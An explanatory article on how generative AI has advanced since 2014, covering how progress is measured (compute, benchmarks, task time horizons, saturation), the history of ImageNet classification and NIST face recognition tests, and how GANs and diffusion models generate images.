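# Generative AI since 2014: how fast it has advanced, compared with earlier AI, and whether the pace will continue

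## What changed after 2014 and how the pace of AI is measured

Generative artificial intelligence is software that learns from large collections of examples to produce new text, pictures, video or computer code. It is part of machine learning, a wider field whose best-known systems in 2014 recognised things, such as the objects in a photograph or a person's face. Some programs already made pictures, but only small, blurred ones.

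Max Roser's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (Our World in Data, 2022) shows nine AI-generated pictures, one for each year from 2014 to 2022, and cites the research paper behind each. The 2014 picture is a pixelated black-and-white face. The 2017 picture shows a nonexistent person and is hard to tell from a photograph. The earlier systems focused on faces, while those of 2021 and 2022 could produce pictures of almost any subject from a written request. In Roser's example, the 2022 system took seconds to produce a photorealistic picture of a crowned Pomeranian on a king's throne, guarded by two tiger soldiers.

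The series slightly exaggerates the change because the 2014 face is grey only as a result of the examples its model learned from. The face comes from *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) by Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, whose model learned from the Toronto Face Database, a collection of small greyscale photographs. The same method also made colour pictures when it learned from colour ones. The blur, however, was a real weakness of the period. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) reported in *Unsupervised Representation Learning*, the source of the second picture in the series, that attempts to generate natural images had met with little success until recently, and that one of the more successful approaches often gave blurry samples.

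When Roser published the series in December 2022, he added that AI systems could not yet produce long, coherent texts. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it working with Claude, Anthropic's language model. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Language models now finish programming jobs that take skilled people days, and more than a billion people use chatbots each week.

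### Neural networks and training

Nearly all of these systems are neural networks, which are very long formulas containing adjustable numbers called weights. A picture enters the formula as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel (three if the picture is in colour). Each unit in the network's first layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing any negative total with zero. The next layer takes these totals and does the same with different weights. Without the simple rule, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, so extra layers would add nothing.

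Training sets the weights without a programmer describing what an eye or a nose looks like. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are nonsense. For each example, the training program compares the network's output with the desired one and computes a loss, a single number for how wrong the output was. Backpropagation then works back through the layers to calculate, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. The program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with the next examples.

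Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took 470 petaFLOP to train (a petaFLOP is a million billion operations). Our World in Data puts PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, at about 2.5 billion petaFLOP, more than five million times as much.

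### Recognising and generating

A classifier is a network that assigns an input to one of a set of labels. Given a photograph, it estimates $p(\text{label} \mid \text{image})$, the probability of each label given that image. It might assign 0.92 to "cat", 0.05 to "dog", and the remaining 0.03 across the other labels. During training, the loss is high when the correct label gets a low probability.

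A generative model instead learns $p(\text{image})$ or $p(\text{text})$, which is how likely each possible image or text is among real ones. It generates by drawing a new sample from that distribution. If the model has learned the distribution well, a sampled image looks like a photograph somebody might have taken. Systems that generate images from a written request learn a variant, $p(\text{image} \mid \text{text})$.

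The two targets differ enormously in size. A classifier with a thousand labels has to divide its probability among a thousand options. The photographs in the Toronto database measure 48 by 48 dots, and with 256 shades of grey per dot there are about $10^{5548}$ possible pictures of that size, almost all of them meaningless speckle. A classifier can also ignore most of what is in front of it, since an ear and some whiskers may settle the matter, whereas a generator has to make every part of the picture fit every other part. The relation between the tasks runs one way. By Bayes' rule,

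$$p(\text{label} \mid \text{image}) = \frac{p(\text{image} \mid \text{label})\,p(\text{label})}{p(\text{image})},$$

so anyone who had a perfect generative model for each label (and knew how common the labels were) could build a classifier from it. A classifier, however good, carries no information about which images are likely in the first place.

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that the most striking successes of deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, had so far come from models that map an input to a label, and that generative models had had "less of an impact". They attributed this partly to computations that nobody could carry out exactly. For example, probabilities have to sum to one, so several kinds of generative model needed a sum over every possible state of the model. Their method avoided this problem by training a network to produce samples without calculating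 their probabilities.

Generating text can be reduced to repeated classification. The probability of a sentence is the probability of its first word, times that of the second word given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. Predicting each word is a classification task in which the labels are the words of the vocabulary. A language model draws one word from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the input, and then predicts the next.

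Generation is also harder to score than classification, because there is no right answer to compare a new face with. Goodfellow and colleagues used a statistical estimate of how probable real photographs were under their model. On faces, the model scored 2,057 (plus or minus 26), against 2,110 (plus or minus 50) for an older method. These scores did not show how important the new model would become. The researchers warned that the estimate was noisy and worked poorly on data with many dimensions, but they knew of nothing better.

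### Capability, inputs and use

Popular accounts of how fast AI is advancing often do not distinguish between what the systems can do, what resources go into building them, and how many people use them.

Inputs are the easiest measure of AI's pace to define. Our World in Data names training compute, algorithms and data as the three fundamental factors. Ability does not rise at a fixed rate as inputs increase. A training run ten times larger may produce a model that is only somewhat better, and a better algorithm can give the same performance with less compute.

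Some measures track how many people use AI, such as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI*, which takes its figures from Microsoft. Use can grow without any improvement in the technology, because a free website can bring millions of people to an existing model. Growth in the share of people using AI must also slow eventually, even if the models are improving faster, because the share cannot pass 100 per cent.

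Most people mean capability when they talk about AI progress, and researchers measure it mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was the benchmark for image classifiers. Researchers can also measure capability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Kwa, West and colleagues at the evaluation group METR, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time that people with the relevant expertise typically need for tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not the AI's speed, and the AI usually works several times faster than the people do.

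### When a benchmark runs out

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score achievable in practice. If the best models' scores are close together but low, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of model may spread them out again. The definition does not depend on human performance. Models can pass the human score and still differ measurably from one another.

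The saturation index divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical uncertainty of that gap to get a ratio $R$, then computes $\exp(-R^2)$. An index near 1 means that the gap is small compared with its uncertainty. To keep the largest tests from dominating the comparison, the method replaces the number of questions with its square root, so a test of 10,000 questions counts as 100. If the best model on that test scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 94%, the index is about 0.91. If the fifth-best scores 85%, the index is about 0.003.

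Of the 60 language benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which they class as high or very high. Among benchmarks less than two years old, the share was already 43%. When they changed the square-root rule to either of its extremes, the benchmarks' ranking barely changed, but fewer than a quarter of them stayed in the same category. It seems safe to say that many benchmarks in current use no longer separate the best models, but the figure of nearly half depends a good deal on this one setting.

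If a test was a valid measure of some ability, saturation, where scores cluster at the top, may mean that models have mastered that ability. But a saturated test can no longer measure improvement, so a flat line along the top of a chart is not evidence that progress has stopped. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes evaluations as "being outpaced by the progress they were built to measure".

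Time horizons have no maximum score, but they also become unreliable when there are too few long tasks to test models on. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released early that year, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The task collection contained few very long tasks, and in January 2026 METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

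### Doubling times and acceleration

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period of time. This growth is easiest to describe by its doubling time. If the doubling time is $d$ months, the quantity grows by a factor of $2^{12/d}$ in a year.

If a time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every seven months, it reaches two hours after seven months, four after 14, eight after 21 and sixteen after 28. The first seven months add one hour and the last seven add eight. On an ordinary chart, the line looks nearly flat at first and steep at the end, wherever the chart ends, so growth always seems to have just sped up. On a logarithmic chart, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount, the same data form a straight line because the doubling time is constant.

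Acceleration, in the sense that matters for comparing periods, is a shortening of the doubling time. The logarithmic line bends upwards. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is $2^{12/7}$, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the recent figure at about 3.6 months: $2^{12/3.6}$, about tenfold a year. Over three years, the slower pace multiplies the horizon by 35 and the faster one by about a thousand. (The later measurements include new and harder tasks, and METR has found the trend somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.)

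News reports often blur the distinction. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described METR's exponential trend as "a doubling in growth" and said AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. If the doubling time stays at seven months, the length of tasks AI can handle doubles over that period, but the growth rate stays constant. An AI that can handle tasks twice as long is also not necessarily twice as good.

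Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and estimated how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time a human needs to do it. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A burst of growth in a model's time horizon across this range could therefore reflect only a modest gain in ability.

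Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that statements such as "exponential improvement" or "hitting the wall" need a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat. AI capability has no such scale. Benchmarks can usually rank models, but they do not establish how far apart the models are, and changing the scale can turn a steady trend into an accelerating one or the reverse.

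Of the three quantities, this objection applies mainly to capability, because the other two are counted in natural units, operations and people. Our World in Data reports that training compute doubled roughly every 20 months for six decades and about every six months after 2010, an acceleration from 1.5-fold to fourfold growth a year. A claim that capability has accelerated is always relative to a chosen scale, but it can still be tested. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits straight and bending trends to earlier models and checks which better predicts the later ones. It repeats the comparison on four separate measures, since a bend that appears on several differently built scales is less likely to result from the way any one of them was built.

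## Image classification and face recognition before generative AI

Image classification programs name the object in a photograph, and face recognition programs match photographs of the same face. For each of these older kinds of AI, researchers ran similar tests for years and published the error rates, so we can calculate how quickly errors fell. The best programs of both kinds came to rely on convolutional neural networks.

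### How a convolutional network classifies a picture

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters a network as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. If each of a thousand units in the first layer had a separate weight for every number, the layer would need about 150 million weights. The network would also have to learn to recognise a cat's ear separately in each part of the picture.

A convolutional network uses small filters instead. A filter is a grid of weights. One that is 7 by 7 pixels and three colours deep has 147 weights. The network places the filter over one corner of the picture, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. It then moves the filter by a pixel or two and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole picture. The totals form a new grid called a feature map, with high values wherever the picture matches the filter's pattern.

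Suppose a filter has negative weights in its left half and matching positive weights in its right half. Over a plain wall, the two halves cancel and the total is near zero. Where a dark area meets a bright area to its right, the total is high, so this filter detects vertical edges. Useful filters like this one emerge during training.

The first layer has dozens of filters, and their feature maps become the input to the second layer. The second layer's filters respond to combinations of edges, such as corners and textures. Filters in later layers respond to larger combinations, such as eyes or wheels. After some layers, a step called max pooling keeps only the highest value in each small block of each feature map. This shrinks the maps and makes the result depend less on exactly where an object is.

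The final layers combine the remaining features into one score $z_i$ for each label. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Scores of 5 for "cat", 2 for "fox" and 1 for "dog" become probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label, so it is 0.07 if the animal is a cat and 4.07 if it is a dog.

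The error signal for each score is the predicted probability minus the desired one, which is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. If the animal is a dog, the signals are +0.936 for "cat", +0.047 for "fox" and −0.983 for "dog". Training pushes the first two scores down and the third up. Backpropagation carries these signals back through the layers to the filters. Each filter's correction is the sum of the contributions from every position it covered, so an ear in one corner of a photograph helps the network to recognise ears anywhere in an image.

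### The ImageNet contest

From 2010, the organisers of the ImageNet contest gave every team the same roughly 1.2 million labelled photographs to train on and scored their programs on new ones. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe the design in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The photographs came from Flickr and search engines, and each had one correct label from a list of 1,000, which included more than 100 breeds of dog. Because a photograph might show several objects but had only one correct label, programs could make five guesses. The top-5 error is the share of photographs for which all five guesses were wrong.

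The winning program in 2010 had a top-5 error of 28.2%. Two years later the winner, AlexNet, reached 15.3%, while the runner-up, which still relied on hand-designed features, reached 26.2%. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet as a network with 60 million weights, five convolutional layers and three final layers that combine their features. Some accounts, including the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), give AlexNet's error as 16.4%, which was its score without extra training photographs from outside the contest.

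Most later winners had more layers. Google's GoogLeNet cut the error to 6.7% in 2014. Very deep networks were difficult to train, however. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), from Microsoft, introduced ResNet, a design that made this easier. In ResNet, a block of layers receives an input $x$ and outputs $x + F(x)$, so it only has to learn the change $F(x)$. If no change is useful, $F(x)$ can be zero and the input passes through unaltered. The team trained networks of up to 152 layers, and several of these combined won the 2015 contest with an error of 3.57%. The 2017 winner reached 2.25%, and the organisers then retired the classification contest.

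Articles about ImageNet often compare these results with a human error rate of about 5%, a figure that comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a photograph beside the list of 1,000 labels, with 13 example pictures for each label. Their first annotator practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 test photographs at about one a minute, with an error rate of 5.1%. GoogLeNet's error rate on the same 1,500 was 6.8%. A second annotator practised on only 100 photographs, labelled 258 test photographs and had an error rate of 12.0%.

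Even the first annotator's error rate of 5.1%, measured on 1,500 photographs, has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points either way. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, from the same Microsoft group, reported an error of 4.94%, the first published result below 5.1%. The difference was far smaller than the margin of error, and the researchers cautioned that the result did not mean machines were better than people at recognising objects in general. ResNet's 3.57% is more clearly below that annotator's error rate, but people could also do better than 5.1%. On the 204 photographs that both annotators labelled, both were wrong on only 2.4%, while GoogLeNet was wrong on 4.9%.

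The human annotators and GoogLeNet also made different kinds of mistakes. More than a third of the first annotator's errors involved closely related categories, such as breeds of dog, and another quarter occurred because the annotator didn't realise the right label was on the list. GoogLeNet had more trouble with small or thin objects, photographs with colour filters, and drawings or sculptures. The contest therefore tested knowledge of 1,000 labels as well as the ability to recognise objects, which favoured the machine.

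### How face recognition works

A face recognition network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called a vector or embedding. If the distance between two vectors is below a chosen threshold, the program reports a match. This works for people who were not in the training data. An ordinary classifier is a poor fit for the task because its list of labels is fixed, and a border agency cannot retrain its network whenever somebody new applies for a passport.

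Earlier deep networks did this indirectly: researchers trained a classifier on a fixed set of people, removed its last layer and used the numbers from the layer before. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained Google's network on the distances themselves. Each training example is a triplet: an anchor photograph $x^a$, another photograph of the same person $x^p$ (the positive), and a photograph of somebody else $x^n$ (the negative). If $f(x)$ is the vector for photograph $x$, the loss is

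$$L=\sum_i \Big[\,\lVert f(x_i^a)-f(x_i^p)\rVert^2-\lVert f(x_i^a)-f(x_i^n)\rVert^2+\alpha\,\Big]_+$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The margin $\alpha$, which they set to 0.2, is how much farther away the stranger must be. If the squared distance is 0.9 to the positive and 1.0 to the negative, the loss is 0.1, and training moves the first pair closer together and the second pair apart. If the stranger is already at 1.3, the loss is zero and nothing changes.

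Most random triplets already satisfy this condition, so training on them does not improve the network. Schroff and colleagues therefore selected difficult triplets from batches of about 1,800 faces. Always choosing the most similar strangers' faces could make training collapse, with every face getting the same vector, so they chose strangers' faces that were slightly farther from the anchor than the positive was, but still within the margin. The final vectors had 128 numbers and fit into 128 bytes.

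The face recognition system FaceNet was trained on 100 to 200 million pictures of about eight million people. In a test with a smaller network, increasing the training set from 2.6 million to 26 million pictures raised the share of true matches the network accepted from 76.3% to 85.1%. Another tenfold increase, to 260 million, raised it only to 86.2%.

Labeled Faces in the Wild was the standard academic test at the time. It consists of 6,000 pairs of photographs, mostly of public figures, and the program has to decide whether each pair shows the same person. Facebook's DeepFace scored 97.35% in 2014, and FaceNet scored 99.63% a year later, with about a seventh as many errors. In 2009, Kumar and colleagues at Columbia University had found that people scored 97.5% on the same test when they saw only the cropped face and 99.2% when they saw the whole photograph, including hair and background.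 DeepFace fell just short of the lower human score, and FaceNet exceeded both.

FaceNet's score corresponds to about 22 mistakes. In 13 of them, it rejected two photographs of the same person, and five of those 13 pairs were mislabeled in the test itself. The test had little room left to measure improvement. It was also easier than many practical uses, because the program compared only two photographs at a time and the scoring allowed a high rate of false matches.

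### Face recognition tests since 1993

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition programs on photographs that their developers have not seen. A program can miss a true match or mistakenly match two different people. A stricter threshold for declaring a match reduces false matches but causes more misses, so miss rates are comparable only at the same rate of false matches.

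The series began with tests by DARPA, the US military research agency. Jackson (2007), in *Industry faces up to NIST challenge for better biometrics*, reports that at one false match per thousand comparisons of different people, programs missed 79% of true matches in 1993, 54% in 1997 and 20% in 2002. From then on, NIST could test new programs on the same visa photographs. Grother, Quinn and Phillips (2011), in *Multiple-Biometric Evaluation (MBE) 2010*, report that the lowest miss rate on these photographs fell from 20% in 2002 to 2.6% in 2006 and 0.3% in 2010.

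From 1993 to 2010, before deep learning, the miss rate fell about 263-fold, halving about every 2.1 years. The photographs changed in 2002, but Phillips, Scruggs and colleagues (2009), in *FRVT 2006 and ICE 2006 Large-Scale Experimental Results*, ran one simple program on both collections and found them similarly difficult. The program missed 87% of matches in the older collection and 80% in the newer one.

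Better photographs can also lower the error rate. Phillips and colleagues found that the best miss rate in 2006, on sharp and evenly lit new photographs, was at least 20 times lower than in 2002. On the old visa photographs it was 7.7 times lower, so the better photographs accounted for the remaining factor of about 2.6.

NIST also tests searches, in which a program must find a person in a large database. Progress was slow at first. Between the tests of 2010 and 2013, the leading developer, NEC, reduced its misses by about 30%, and other developers reduced theirs by around 10%. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, then repeated the October 2013 test exactly, with the same 1.6 million people in the database. The best program of 2013 had failed to rank the right person first in 4.1% of searches, while the best program of June 2018 failed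 in 0.23%. NIST (2018) summarised this as a twentyfold improvement and credited convolutional networks, which all the top programs used.

The halving time is the length of the period divided by the number of halvings, $\log_2(\text{error at start}/\text{error at end})$. The table gives halving times for both fields, using AlexNet's 16.4% error because that result used only the contest's own photographs.

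| Test | Period | Change in error | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-5 error | 2010–2012 | 28.2% to 16.4% | 31 months |
| ImageNet, top-5 error | 2012–2015 | 16.4% to 3.57% | 16 months |
| ImageNet, top-5 error | 2015–2017 | 3.57% to 2.25% | 36 months |
| Comparing two faces | 1993–2002 | 79% to 20% | 54 months |
| Comparing two faces, same visa photographs | 2002–2010 | 20% to 0.3% | 16 months |
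| Searching 1.6 million people, best developer | 2010–2013 | about 30% fewer misses | about 80 months |
| Searching 1.6 million people, right person first | 2013–2018 | 4.1% to 0.23% | 13 months |
| Same search, strict limit on false matches | 2013–2018 | 9.7% to 1.6% | 22 months |

Convolutional networks clearly ended a slow period in face searches, but they may not have made progress faster than ever before. Errors on the visa photographs had halved almost as quickly between 2002 and 2010 without them. The halving times differ by three months, which means little because comparing two visa photographs is a different task from searching a police database. The 2013–2018 improvement also depends on the scoring, since misses fell sixfold rather than nearly twentyfold when false matches were strictly limited.

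More recent results are harder to place on the same curve. In July 2024, ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported a miss rate of 0.15% for NEC, but NIST had moved to a more difficult database in 2018. In August 2026, the French vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in NIST's latest search test. According to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026), the company came first in every police-photograph scenario, including one with 12 million people, and made over 40% fewer errors on visa photographs than with its 2025 entry. If the entries were a year apart, errors were halving every 16 months or less. But this is one company's improvement, and some of it may have been catching up with competitors.

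### What happens near zero error

An error rate cannot fall below zero, so progress measured in percentage points has to slow down. The error rate of ImageNet winners fell by nearly 13 points between 2012 and 2015 but by only 1.3 between 2015 and 2017. Halving times do not have this problem, because a drop from 4% to 2% counts the same as a drop from 0.4% to 0.2%. ImageNet progress slowed by this measure too, from a rate of one halving every 16 months in the first period to one every 36 months in the second.

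Wrong labels in a test can make steady progress look like a slowdown. Suppose that 0.3% of the labels are wrong, roughly the share Russakovsky and colleagues found in their ImageNet sample, and that each wrong label counts as an error. If a program's real error starts at 3% and halves every year, its measured error falls from 3.3% to 1.8%, 1.05%, 0.68% and 0.49%. That is a drop of 45% in the first year but only 28% in the fourth.

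NIST's face recognition test was already close to this limit in 2018. In a database of 12 million people, the best program failed to put the right person first in 0.45% of searches. Grother and colleagues corrected for faults in the test data, which lowered the figure to 0.27%, so those faults accounted for about 40% of the apparent misses. Once a benchmark is saturated, researchers need a harder test to find out whether the technology is still improving, and harder tests of face recognition were easy to find.

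### Poor photographs and differences between groups

Face recognition programs make the fewest errors on good photographs of people facing the camera. In 2002, NIST found that the best programs confirmed 90% of identities indoors but only 50% outdoors, at a false match rate of 1%. In 2006, the lowest miss rate was 0.8% when both photographs had controlled lighting and 11% when one of them did not. NIST's *Performance of Facial Recognition Software Continues to Improve* reports that in 2013 searches failed about three times as often with webcam pictures as with better ones.

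Convolutional networks coped much better with poor pictures and faces turned away from the camera, but they still had other difficulties in the 2018 test. The best program's miss rate rose from 0.32% when the photographs were two years apart to 1.6% when they were 18 years apart, and another developer's rose from 0.94% to 11.1%. None of the five programs that NIST tested on twins could tell identical twins apart. With 12 million people in the database and a strict limit on false matches, even the best program missed 10.7% of the people it should have found. Often it had ranked the right person first, but with a similarity score too low to distinguish the match from a chance resemblance.

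In NIST's tests, many face recognition programs are more accurate for men than for women, and more accurate for people with lighter skin than darker skin, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*. False match rates are often more than 100 times higher for the worst-served group than for the best-served one, but the difference is often less than one percentage point.

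Both can be true because the rates are low. If a program wrongly matches one pair in 100,000 for one group and one in 1,000 for another, the difference is only about 0.1 percentage points. But a search compares a face with everyone in the database. If the database holds a million people, those rates would produce about ten false matches for a person in the first group and about a thousand for a person in the second, unless the operator set a stricter threshold.

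The headline miss rates also count only searches for people who are in the database. In a criminal investigation the culprit may not be in it, and police often set the program to return the most similar faces anyway, which a person then judges. In 2020 police arrested Christopher Gatlin for an assault he didn't commit, after a face recognition system suggested him as a possible match. He spent 17 months in jail and needed two years to clear his name, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

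## How computers learned to generate images and video

Image generation grew partly out of image classification. Training a generator requires a measure of error, and in 2014 nobody could write a formula for how realistic a picture looks. Goodfellow and colleagues used a classifier instead. Their generative adversarial network, or GAN, has a generator that makes pictures and a discriminator that classifies pictures as photographs or fakes. Training makes the discriminator better at spotting fakes and the generator better at producing fakes that the discriminator classifies as photographs.

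### How a GAN learns

The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a picture $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes a picture $x$ and outputs $D(x)$, an estimate of the probability that the picture is a photograph. One quantity, $V$, scores both networks:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x}[\ln D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\ln(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is an average over photographs and the second is an average over generated pictures. $V$ is highest when the discriminator gives photographs values near 1 and generated pictures values near 0. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise $V$ and the generator's weights to lower it.

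In one training step, the program draws a batch of photographs and a batch of lists of random numbers, which the generator turns into pictures. Suppose the discriminator gives a photograph 0.9 and a fake 0.2. Together they contribute $\ln 0.9 + \ln 0.8$, or about −0.33, to $V$, and backpropagation adjusts the discriminator's weights to bring that figure closer to zero. The program then generates a new batch of fakes and runs them through the discriminator, keeping its weights fixed. Backpropagation through the discriminator finds how each pixel would have to change to raise $D$. It then continues into the generator and adjusts its weights to change the pixels in that direction, so the generator learns without ever receiving a photograph as input.

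The generator's early fakes are so poor that this correction almost vanishes. If the discriminator gives a fake a 0.01 probability of being real, a small change in the score behind that probability changes $\ln(1-D)$ by only 1% as much. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained the generator to raise $\ln D(G(z))$ instead. This has the same end point, but in this example the correction is about 99 times as strong.

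They also proved that the best discriminator for a given generator outputs $p_{\text{data}}/(p_{\text{data}}+p_g)$, where $p_{\text{data}}$ is how common a picture is among photographs and $p_g$ is how common it is among fakes. A picture four times as common among photographs as among fakes gets 0.8. When the generator matches the photographs, every picture gets 0.5. The proof that training reaches this point assumes networks with enough capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step, and neither assumption holds in practice.

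In practice, GAN training was notoriously unstable. Most neural networks train by reducing a single loss, but in a GAN, each network's update changes the other network's loss. In a simple game with the same problem, one player adjusts $x$ to lower the product $xy$, while the other adjusts $y$ to raise it. The balance point is $x=y=0$, but if both players adjust at once in small steps, they circle that point and slowly drift away from it. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) called this failure to settle the largest problem facing GANs.

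Its most common harmful form was mode collapse, in which the generator turns many different lists of random numbers into nearly the same picture. Suppose the training pictures are handwritten digits and the discriminator rates 1s as the most realistic fakes. The generator's updates shift its output towards 1s until the discriminator learns to reject them. The output then shifts to 7s, and the cycle can continue without the generator ever covering all ten digits. According to the tutorial, complete collapse was rare, but partial collapse was common. For example, a batch might contain several views of the same dog.

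### From thumbnails to convincing faces

The faces generated in 2014 measured 48 by 48 pixels. Earlier attempts to build larger GANs from convolutional networks had failed, but in 2015 Radford and colleagues designed DCGAN, which trained reliably on several collections of pictures. They replaced fixed pooling steps with convolutions that learn how to shrink or enlarge a picture, and removed most of the layers in which every unit connects to every unit in the previous layer. They also used batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values across a batch of pictures to a standard average and spread. Without it, their generators produced the same picture every time. DCGAN made 64-by-64 colour pictures, including faces learned from about 350,000 cropped photographs.

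The generator's lists of random numbers had a usable structure. Radford and colleagues averaged the lists behind three pictures of smiling women, subtracted the average for women with neutral expressions and added the average for neutral men. From the resulting list, the generator produced pictures of smiling men. In another experiment, they switched off the feature maps that responded to windows in generated bedrooms. The network mostly stopped drawing windows and put other objects in their place.

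The discriminator, though trained only to spot fakes, also learned features that helped to recognise objects. After it was trained on ImageNet photographs without their labels, a simple classifier using its features sorted CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, with 82.8% accuracy. A rival method for learning from unlabelled pictures reached 84.3%.

Larger pictures made GANs less stable, because fine detail makes a fake easier to spot. When real and generated pictures are too easy to tell apart, the corrections to the generator can point in almost random directions. Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017), in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, started with pictures of 4 by 4 pixels and added layers to both networks until the pictures reached 1,024 by 1,024. They faded in each new layer gradually to avoid disrupting the layers already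 trained. The networks learned the overall layout of a face before its details, and training reached comparable quality two to six times faster.

Karras and colleagues also noticed that mode collapse often happened within about a dozen batches, after the discriminator's updates overshot. As one remedy, they gave the discriminator a measure of how much the pictures in a batch differed, so that it could easily identify a batch of near-identical faces as fake.

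The number of pixels had grown about 455-fold in 40 months, doubling every four and a half months. Pixel count is a poor measure of quality, since any photo editor can enlarge a blurred face, but these faces had detail to match their size. The generator still offered little control over a face's features. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, redesigned it so that separate layers controlled different aspects of a face.

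Their design, StyleGAN, first passes the random list through an eight-layer network to get a second list, $w$. A second network then builds every picture from the same small grid of learned numbers. At each of its layers, numbers computed from $w$ set the average and spread of every feature map, and these settings are called "styles". Taking the coarse layers' styles from a second face changes the pose, face shape and glasses. The middle layers' styles change the facial features and whether the eyes are open, and the finest layers' styles mainly change the colours. Separate random noise at each layer places individual hairs and pores. Some StyleGAN pictures contained blobs like water droplets, which StyleGAN2 removed by changing how the layers rescale their values, as *A Survey on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) explains.

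### Diffusion models

A diffusion model needs only one network, which is trained toward a fixed target. Diffusion models date from 2015, but *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) was the first paper to show that they could produce high-quality pictures.

The method starts by ruining photographs. Over 1,000 steps, a program fades a photograph $x_0$ slightly and adds a little random noise each time. The arithmetic allows a jump straight to any step $t$:

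$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is pure noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. With the settings Ho and colleagues chose, the photograph and the noise have about equal weight after 250 steps (0.72 and 0.69). After 500 steps the weights are 0.28 and 0.96, and at the end the photograph's weight is below 0.01.

For each training example, the program picks a photograph, a random step and random noise, mixes them, and has the network $\epsilon_\theta$ predict the noise from the mixture. The loss is the squared error of that prediction:

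$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\big]$$

To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and runs the steps backwards:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

At each step it subtracts a small part of the predicted noise, rescales the result and adds a little fresh noise $z$ (none at the last step). The factor $\alpha_t$ is the fading at that one step, and $\sigma_t$ sets the amount of fresh noise.

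The program removes noise in many small steps because a single step would produce a grey blur. Pure noise could have come from almost any photograph, and the guess with the lowest squared error is the average of them all. A small step leaves many pictures possible. Once a faint outline has emerged, far fewer pictures fit it, so the next prediction can be more specific.

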